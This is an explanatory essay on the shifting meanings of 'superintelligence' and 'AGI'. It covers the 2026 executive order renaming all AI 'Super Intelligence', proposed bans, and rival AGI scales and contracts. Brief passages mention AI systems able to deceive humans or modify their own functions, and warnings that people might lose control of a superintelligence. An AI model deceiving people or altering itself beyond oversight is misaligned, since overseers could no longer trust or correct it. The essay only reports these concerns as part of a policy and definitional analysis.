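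In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that will "always work for, in service of, people". He preferred systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, to a single unlimited and highly autonomous machine. Bostrom would accept "medical superintelligence" for a program far ahead of every doctor, because the restriction is clear from the phrase. "Humanist" sounds like a promise about values and obscures the fact that the system no longer has to be good at virtually everything. Suleyman's plan is closer to Drexler's AI services than to Bostrom's superintelligence.

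All three adjectives imply a good outcome, while Bostrom's definition is neutral. The companies needed the adjectives partly because "superintelligence" alone had come to worry people.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the political strategist Steve Bannon. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. The preface defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

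That is close to Bostrom's definition, but a prohibition has to cover the doubtful cases that Bostrom could leave aside, because a regulator has to tell a company whether its next model is legal. The definition also depends on performance, which nobody can measure until the company has already developed the system.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published a bill on 23 September 2026 that would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The second criterion is new, and might cover a program that could design pandemic viruses but do nothing else, which Bostrom wouldn't call superintelligent. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological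 weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Testers can look for these before a system is superhuman. The drafting would need care, because a ban on systems that can deceive humans could cover a poker program that bluffs.

Under the bill, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, though Casar said it would not pause all AI systems. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants limits on the technology, praised the two lawmakers for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call it preferred "a more measured approach".

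### From "pure genius" to Super Intelligence

One day before Sanders and Casar published their bill, President Donald Trump applied the same word to all AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces his search for a new name back to July 2025, when Trump said that he couldn't stand the word "artificial" and called the technology "pure genius". In December 2025 he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he opened a poll on his social network, Truth Social, with options including "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence.

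Trump announced "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He told the delegates that all US documents "and hopefully the world's" would use it from then on, and added, "Let's see if I have any power." Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, noted that the word already meant intelligence beyond human abilities. She asked the White House whether Trump meant that concept and got no immediate reply. His earlier candidates for the name suggest that he didn't, since "extreme intelligence" has no technical meaning and all of them work mainly as praise.

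After the speech, a State Department official instructed American diplomats to "change all references" in their documents and positions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the new term at the UN Security Council the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump held another poll, in which "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

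### What the order changes

The order requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Where the rule applies, agencies also "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order's naming rule applies only as far as the law permits, and that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until amended. Because only Congress can change the wording of a statute, the president's instructions to officials do not change the scope of any existing AI law.

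The order gives Super Intelligence the same definition that Congress had already given artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Stanciuc noted that the technology and its legal definition were unchanged and only the name was new.

Trump meant the borrowed definition to be temporary. He gave Kratsios 60 days to draft legal language for Congress that would define Super Intelligence and might change the statutory definition of AI. The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026, and no draft appears to have become public. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still defined the new term with the old statutory wording.

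Kratsios could solve the problem in at least two ways. He could propose changing only the name, so that statutes would refer to all AI as Super Intelligence. Or he could define Super Intelligence more narrowly, as only the most capable systems, which would move the term back towards its older meaning. Officials would then need a term for other AI, and the obvious choice is "artificial intelligence", which Trump has told them not to acknowledge.

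### Is a spam filter Super Intelligence?

The borrowed definition of artificial intelligence, from *15 U.S.C. § 9401(3)*, is broad enough to cover an ordinary spam filter. Its first sentence requires a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence a real or virtual environment, for objectives that humans have set. A spam filter is machine-based, and people have given it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It predicts whether each message is spam and decides where to put it, which changes the user's mailbox, a virtual environment.

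The statute goes on to describe AI systems as perceiving environments, turning those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and using the models to formulate options. A filter that learns does all of this. It takes in the text of messages, along with reports from users who click "spam", and counts how often each word occurs in each kind of mail. Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that "prize" occurs in 20% of spam but in only 0.5% of other messages. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a message containing "prize" is spam is

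(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.005) ≈ 0.98,

so the filter moves it to the junk folder. Programmers were building filters like this by the early 2000s. A cruder filter, which only checks the sender against a list of addresses that somebody typed in, would probably fall outside the definition because it builds no model. The definition does have a lower limit, then, but a program can pass it without being better than a person at anything.

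The order's definition of Super Intelligence includes the learning filter. A law that prohibited superintelligence using the same definition would ban the filter, along with route planners, speech recognition, fraud detection at banks and software that analyzes X-rays. It would ban nearly all AI, including the systems that Casar hopes will bring medical breakthroughs.

| Source | What counts as superintelligence | Must it beat people at nearly everything? | Does a spam filter count? |
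|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | An intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | Yes | No |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | An AI that helps each person reach their own goals | Unclear | No |
| Suleyman, 2025 | Very advanced, problem-focused AI that serves people | No | No |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Yes | No |
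| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | AI that exceeds human cognition across domains, or could destroy humanity | No, if it could destroy humanity | No |
| Executive order, 2026 | Anything that meets the statutory definition of AI | No | Yes |

Sanders and Casar wrote their own definition into their bill, and the executive order can't override it, so a court is unlikely to jail someone for making ordinary AI such as a spam filter. Confusion is more likely in texts that don't define their terms, such as speeches, opinion polls, headlines and joint statements by governments. For example, the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligent AI, but State Department officials also have instructions to write "Super Intelligence" for all AI. A diplomat who followed both would have to propose a ban on Super Intelligence while promoting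 American Super Intelligence abroad. Wiley lists that promotion among the efforts Kratsios described to the Security Council.

The AI industry normally writes "superintelligence" as one word, but journalists don't consistently use spelling to separate the two meanings, and listeners can't hear the difference. Roll Call quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins", while Hendrix prints a nearly identical remark with the term as two capitalized words. Walker uses two words without capitals.

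### Reasons for the new name

Trump mainly objects that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The word can mean real but made by people, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial flowers. The philosopher John Haugeland raised the same point in 1985 and suggested "synthetic intelligence", because synthetic diamonds are real diamonds.

The administration also argues that the name "artificial intelligence", which the computer scientist John McCarthy used in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, no longer fits the technology. According to Stanciuc, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The order argues that the leading systems now go well beyond copying or automating separate parts of human intelligence. That is true of the leading models of late 2026, which have proved theorems that no person had proved.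 Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defended the change on similar grounds, telling Giella that the new term doesn't create a technological revolution but "acknowledges the direction of the one already underway".

These are decent arguments for dropping "artificial" and for giving the most capable systems their own name, but not for calling every system "super". The order's arguments are based on frontier systems, which the order says have gone beyond automating one small part of human work. Yet it applies the new name to every system the statute covers, including the many that do only that.

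Another purpose was to promote the technology. The order states that federal terminology should reflect the "limitless opportunities" that the technology creates. Walker connects the timing with protests over data centres, fears about jobs and warnings from Trump's advisers that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the November elections. Hendrix connects it with the administration's stated aim of global technological dominance. In the UN speech, Trump promised to encourage Super Intelligence, "not rein it in".

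"Super intelligence" was a strange term for Trump to choose if he wanted to reassure people. Jason Blazakis argued in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that Trump had entered a dispute between people who expect superintelligence to bring a utopia and people to whom it "evokes the possibility of doomsday". Trump seemed to notice the second meaning in December, when he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super". In *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, Litt (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint to Trump's, that people who talk about AI already stress intelligence too much and artifice too little. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts thought the new term more aspirational than accurate.

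Blazakis names Yudkowsky and Soares as the clearest voices of the second camp, but he takes their view from their 2025 book, so it isn't a reaction to the renaming. The new usage does make their argument harder to state. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, but the government's term "Super Intelligence" includes mail-sorting software that programmers built decades ago. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has the same problem, since it calls for prohibiting something that official documents now describe as already in use.

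### Who uses it

Several company heads adopted the term quickly. Trump posted two pages of a document on Truth Social, and Stanciuc reported that the second carried the signatures of six technology leaders, including Zuckerberg, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) described what the executives signed as a separate accord, which is more plausible because only a president can issue an executive order. Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, his AI business, SpaceXSI. Zuckerberg used the new term on a call with investors in October, and Huang defended it in an interview.

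But people at the same companies still use the word in its older sense. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that people might not keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", a description that doesn't fit the software Meta already runs.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued his own order directing state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" federal officials adopt. Representative Ted Lieu, also of California, predicted that Congress would refuse the new name too, but said he would use it for a frontier language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. Lieu therefore accepts the administration's argument, but only for those systems.

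Wiley was more concerned about the paperwork of translating between terms if the federal ones diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards that many companies follow, has already announced that it is updating its communications.

On 8 October, Trump declared that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY", but his own White House still used the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which relayed a report by Axios. Even the web page with the executive order had a menu that included "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.gov.

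Giella found that agencies had mostly complied with the order but still mixed the terms two months later. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its supply chain initiative, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times later on the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but six of the 12 projects on its list have "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS).

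Trump called for an "AI Force" in September, and by 4 October it had become the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Giella, who calls it a task force, reports that it has since issued guidance on how companies should comply with the law when they use AI. Readers who know "superintelligence" only in its older sense, machines that outthink humanity, might expect the group to be preparing for such machines.

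The same misunderstanding could do harm in an emergency. On 13 November 2026 a telecommunications failure grounded all flights in the United States, and a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, about suggestions that an AI error was to blame. Mullin answered, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," and said he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix thought he was almost joking. But a listener who took "SI" in Bostrom's sense would have heard a cabinet secretary decline to rule out that a superhuman machine had grounded the flights.

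### Two ways to lose a meaning

"Singularity" changed its meaning over about twenty years, mostly because people liked Kurzweil's version and repeated it. People attached more promises to the word as it spread, so Kurzweil needed a long answer to explain what he meant by it. Trump's order took a week to change "superintelligence", and it removed meaning from the word. The older definition required only that machines exceed human intelligence, which is one of the seven claims people had bundled into "singularity". The order drops that requirement too, and keeps only the word itself and a hint of abundance in the preamble.

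The damage is also easier to repair, because the order binds only one branch of one government and a later president can revoke it, which nobody could do with a bestseller. Researchers, most of the press and several of the companies that praised the new name still use "superintelligence" for something that doesn't yet exist. But anyone addressing the American public now has to explain which meaning they intend, as the Singularity Institute had to in 2012.

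## AGI as a comparison with human breadth

"AGI" (artificial general intelligence) acquired its many meanings over more than twenty years, as companies and researchers wrote their own definitions, whereas a presidential order gave "superintelligence" a second meaning within a week. Most of these AGI definitions are fairly clear on their own, but they measure different things, so one machine can satisfy some of them and fail others.

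### Two origins

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland about how new technologies could upset the balance between armed states. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. They didn't have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He worried that a fully automated war machine would not get tired or "resist being herded into senseless wars", as human workers and soldiers do.

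Gubrud treated the singularity separately from AGI, as a possible result of it. Later in the same paper, he cited Vinge's 1993 essay and explained that human-level machines might help to improve themselves and so produce an explosion of intelligence.

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who made the term popular, didn't know of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", implied that all existing AI was weak, which seemed insulting to the builders of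 the chess champion Deep Blue. John Searle had also already used it in philosophy for the thesis that a computer program can literally have a mind.

The word "general" distinguished AGI from narrow AI. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, explains that the AI systems of the early 2000s each did one specific thing, such as reading zip codes or detecting credit card fraud, and that "general" pointed towards something much more capable. On the blog New Savanna, Bill Benzon gives the singularity a larger role. He thinks Vinge's essay gave people a new reason to care about AI's grand ambitions, and that Goertzel and others then rebranded the field to match those ambitions. He may be right about the mood of the time, but Goertzel doesn't mention the singularity in his own account of choosing the name. Another advantage of "AGI" was that scientists could use it at conferences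 without predicting the end of the human era.

Gubrud had used the human brain as his standard, and most later definitions also compare machines with humans, but the one in Goertzel and Pennachin's book does not. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as requiring "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve new ones. A machine much less intelligent than a person could meet this definition, while one that outperformed everyone at everything could fail it if it learned nothing after its release.

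### What the main definitions measure

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the system must be highly autonomous, a tool that makes a lawyer ten times as fast doesn't count if the lawyer still directs it. But the Charter doesn't define "most", and the threshold would differ depending on whether work is measured by tasks, hours or wages. The definition also includes physical work, so a system that could do every desk job might fall short in an economy where most people work in jobs like nursing, building and cooking. The threshold also depends on what work an economy pays for. In a country where four in five workers farm the land, a fleet of autonomous farm machines might qualify even if it couldn't do any work that requires reading.

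OpenAI has also used a looser definition of AGI that leaves out work and autonomy. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans."

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), instead separates depth from breadth, which people tend to treat as one. Depth, or performance, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks at which it reaches a given level. Together they make a grid, shown here with examples from 2023, most of which the blog Zbigatron reproduces.

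| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar models |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
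| 5. Superhuman: better than everybody | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

A program reaches a higher level in the narrow column by getting better at its own task. In the general column, its level depends on how well it does at most tasks, so excelling at a minority of them doesn't raise it. Suppose a model beats 99% of skilled adults at a third of all tasks, 60% of them at another third, and 10% at the rest. It passes the 50th percentile at two-thirds of tasks, so it is Competent AGI if two-thirds counts as "most". It isn't Expert AGI, because it reaches Expert level at only a third of tasks.

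DeepMind's researchers label the bottom right cell "artificial superintelligence", so on their scale superintelligence is the last level of AGI. Their six principles, as summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, include not looking for a single endpoint and judging what a system could do, whether or not anybody has deployed it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) noted that systems of about 2024 reached only the first level of the general column. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also objected to classifying a system's breadth as either narrow or general. They proposed five degrees of breadth instead.

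*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score AGI. Its 33 authors include Bengio, who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and Marcus, who mocked the claim that the singularity had begun. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on which mental abilities tend to go together. Most modern intelligence tests are based on this theory. The paper takes ten broad abilities from it, gives each ten points, and adapts the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. A total of 100 means AGI.

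| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

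The points divide further. Retrieval, for example, has six points for producing ideas fluently and four for not making things up. Both models got four points for fluency and none for not making things up. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. A system with 90 points and a zero for storing memories would suffer from "amnesia", because it would have to relearn its user's circumstances in every conversation.

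Full marks are also harder to get than the definition suggests. They require mastering everything on the list, from calculus to judging which of two notes is higher, which many well-educated adults haven't done. The scale has a ceiling, too, because its mathematics tests go no further than calculus. GPT-5 already scored ten out of ten for mathematics in 2025, and the leading models, which now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, get the same score.

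### Which humans, and with what tools

All these definitions compare machines with people, but they differ in which people they use. Fewer than one person in a thousand speaks Finnish, so a program that knows fifty words of it would outperform more than 99% of humanity while knowing less Finnish than almost every Finn. DeepMind's grid avoids this problem by comparing machines with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues, who also worked at Google DeepMind and include Legg, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample makes more sense for them because they want to test ten basic faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition, rather than trades or languages.

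For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues would work out what share of the sample the machine outperforms. A machine below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some things most people can do. One above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anybody. They illustrated this only with imaginary systems. In March 2026 they still found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition.

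Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. If a model misremembers facts but can look them up online, Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness, much like using an enormous prompt because a model can't form lasting memories. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human sample access to the same tools. They admit that this is a little like saying people become more intelligent when given a calculator. But customers use the whole system, and developers often don't disclose enough for outsiders to test the model without its tools. Neither choice is wrong, but the model gets credit for facts it looks up only under Burnell and colleagues' approach.

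Other definitions use different measures. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills outside its training data, so what it already knows doesn't count. Marcus's 2022 definition, cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires flexibility as well as reliability comparable to a human's. The paper also lists a definition that puts AGI at the point where AI performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", which is close to what Bostrom means by superintelligence. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, measures tasks by how long they take a person. As AISafety.info describes his scheme, a "1-second AGI" can do most things that take people a second, such as recognising an object, and a "1-month AGI" can do most things that take them a month, such as developing a new app.

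Small differences in wording also matter. Toner's list of rival definitions includes one from Google DeepMind, which requires AI to be as capable as humans at *most* cognitive tasks, and one from its head, Demis Hassabis, which requires *all* the cognitive capabilities humans have. GPT-5 had virtually no long-term memory, so it couldn't have met Hassabis's definition even if it met DeepMind's.

### A definition in a contract

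One definition of AGI had legal consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to its technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" would have been hard to argue over in court. The two companies reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

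Profit is easier to verify than general intelligence, because an accountant can check it. But as a test of AGI it would admit too much, since Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions without being intelligent. It would also exclude a machine that could do everything people do if its owner gave it away, or if competitors forced the price down to the cost of running it.

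In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, but OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI.

Under a new agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't use the word "AGI", but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. As of late 2026, OpenAI could therefore declare AGI without changing what it owes Microsoft.

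OpenAI also published new principles that month, titled *Our principles*. AGI is less prominent in them than in the Charter, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted, but the document still mentions working with "other AGI efforts".

### Human level as a minimum

AGI keeps at most a weakened form of the first of the seven claims that people bundled into "singularity". Vinge required intelligence greater than a human's, while most definitions of AGI require only intelligence equal to a human's. The other six claims become separate questions: whether the machine then improves itself, how fast things change, whether anybody can foresee the result, whether people merge with machines, whether people grow rich, and when it all happens.

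Hendrycks and colleagues name some of these possibilities. "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research and development without people. "Replacement AI" does almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, which makes human labour economically obsolete. They add that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Someone can therefore consistently expect AGI within five years and doubt that an intelligence explosion will ever follow, a position that was hard to express in the old vocabulary.

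The definition of AGI doesn't require greater-than-human intelligence, but the first machine to meet it would very likely have it. Most definitions set a minimum across many abilities, and machines don't improve evenly. AISafety.info's glossary points out that by the time an AI reaches the human level at its worst subject, it will probably be far beyond that level at its best. Gubrud gave another reason in 1997, writing that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," because a machine doesn't tire and its owner can copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling.

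The use of human ability as the standard was a later addition. Good and Vinge expected machines to surpass people soon, and neither needed a test for when machines had matched them. Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition may not matter in machines, and that machines may have processes that people lack. A scale built from human abilities lowers a machine's score for lacking those unneeded parts and gives it no credit for the processes that people don't have.

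"AGI" also introduces a threshold that people can claim to have reached. The end of the human era would be obvious, but a company can plausibly announce that its system has reached 100 points, or the median of skilled adults, and others can dispute it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever sets the definition also determines when people can say "we have arrived", and that this affects share prices, regulation and research budgets. OpenAI's Charter and its deal with Microsoft introduced money as a measure. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and DeepMind's don't include it, so it is part of some versions of AGI but not essential to the idea.

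### The case for dropping the term

Toner argued in 2026 that "AGI" had once been a useful term but no longer was. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single central point. While AI was far from all of them, the term gave people a rough direction to look in, and the differences between the ideas didn't matter. They might never have mattered if machines had progressed from mouse to chimpanzee to human, because they would have met every definition at about the same time. But progress has been uneven, so AI now meets some definitions and falls well short of others. She dates the problem to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because it was clearly general but clearly not at the human level in most ways.

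Her evidence is that serious people claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was a decade or more away. One speaker may mean a chatbot with search tools, another an AI that could run civilisation by itself, and a third a conscious replica of a human brain.

Toner suggests naming the specific development one expects to change things. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion would name fully automated AI research, while someone worried about permanent job loss would name AI as adaptable as people. To express the general idea that AI still has a long way to go, she recommends "superintelligence", which is also vague but refers to something further off. One of her readers doubted this recommendation, having already seen misleading definitions of that word too. The doubt looks well founded now that the executive order of September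 2026 has applied "Super Intelligence" to all AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology and dispute that ability brings power, object for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that even an agreed definition of AGI would not identify a point of practical importance, because no level of ability suddenly changes the economy. Change comes slowly, as businesses and institutions adapt. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and immediately affected world politics. A company's announcement of AGI would give employers and lawmakers no particular reason to act differently the next day.

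This argument is persuasive for offices and hospitals but weaker for AI research, where one laboratory could use a new system to develop its successor without waiting for anyone else to adapt. In that case, however, the milestone that matters is Toner's automated research, which a system might reach while failing half of the tests for AGI.

The heads of two leading companies have also become critical of the term. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that it wasn't very useful because people define it in several ways, and that definitions based on work are a problem because work keeps changing. The second point is a fair criticism of his own company's Charter, which defines AGI by the work it can do. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI meanwhile kept raising money on the promise of building AGI.

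Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that talking about AGI was like talking in 1995 about the day somebody would build a "supercomputer". Computers kept getting faster, but there was no particular day when they became supercomputers. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published shortly before, he used the term "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Millions of copies would run at ten to a hundred times human speed, which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre.

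Amodei's description of "powerful AI" is considerably more demanding than "AGI", though the name sounds milder. It again requires greater-than-human intelligence and adds great speed of thought, and its millions of copies working together resemble Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. The description's main merit is that it is easier to check than a phrase such as "most cognitive tasks", but somebody who hears only the name could apply it to almost any large model.

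### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some people defend the term by applying it to existing systems. Four professors at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that language models already are AGI by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they began by rejecting what they consider false requirements. They argue that general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every subject, resemble a human brain or exceed human ability, because no individual person would pass such a test either. It doesn't need a body, since nobody doubted Stephen Hawking's intelligence when he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. It also doesn't have to generate profit, which is at most one result of general intelligence.

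They then set out three tiers of evidence. The first is the ability to converse. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in student olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They judged that the leading models had met the first two, and that nobody should demand the third. Models have since proved conjectures, so even the third tier now looks less distant.

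The comparison with individual people is the best part of this argument. It shows that the test is odd, because most educated adults would lose points on it. But people and machines have different kinds of gaps. Most people can't do research mathematics, but nearly all can remember on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday. GPT-5 was the other way round. Chen and colleagues could answer that a person with severe amnesia can still be intelligent, as can Drexler's expert, whose drug stops new memories from forming. That is true, though an employer would hesitate to let either run a long project alone. The dispute is then about whether "general" refers to how well someone thinks or to the range of jobs they could do.

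In people, success in one demanding field is decent evidence of competence in many others, because human abilities tend to go together. Machines trained on enormous quantities of text may not follow the same pattern, so an olympiad medal is weaker evidence of what else they can do.

Aguilera Briones tested a typical claim that AGI has arrived, that current systems outperform a well-educated adult at *many* cognitive tasks, against several families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions that measure task performance. It uses the well-educated adult standard from Hendrycks and colleagues but omits their requirement of all ten abilities. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using evidence published in 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is closer to a careful reading than to an experiment. Still, the results agree with what the other sources found using their own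 tests.

| Definition | What it measures | Language models of 2025 and early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "General" as opposed to narrow | Range of tasks | Pass |
| OpenAI's Charter | Share of paid work done better than people | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |
| Morris and colleagues | Level reached at most tasks | Emerging AGI only |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Fail, with 57 out of 100 for GPT-5 |
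| Chollet | Efficiency in learning new skills | Fail, with 24% for the best entry in a 2025 contest |
| Chen and colleagues | Flexible competence, compared with one person | Pass |

Stronger models have come out since, and new tests would probably change some of these results, though not necessarily together. Better proofs can't raise GPT-5's mathematics score, which is already full marks, and better memory would do little for a model's olympiad record. Opinion is divided too. At a Harvard panel in September 2026, Ken Archer, who leads work on responsible AI products at Microsoft, put the probability that AI will ever achieve general intelligence at zero, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jackson Kernion of Anthropic disagreed, saying that the models differ from people in experience, not ability.

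Aguilera Briones doesn't expect more evidence about machines to settle the dispute over AGI, because the definitions differ on what counts as an achievement. Instead, Aguilera Briones proposes that public institutions decide who may certify a definition, who may revise it and who profits from the verdict. The expert panel in OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft would have been a private version of such an institution. The companies dropped the panel six months later, before OpenAI had made any AGI declaration for it to verify.

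## Transformative AI as a measure of effect

Most disputes about AGI concern which abilities to count and which people to compare a machine with. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) avoided both questions by defining "transformative AI" in terms of its consequences, as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the rise of farming or of industry. At the time, Karnofsky ran a large grant-making organisation that was about to make risks from AI a priority. The term is unrelated to the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, as AISafety.info points out.

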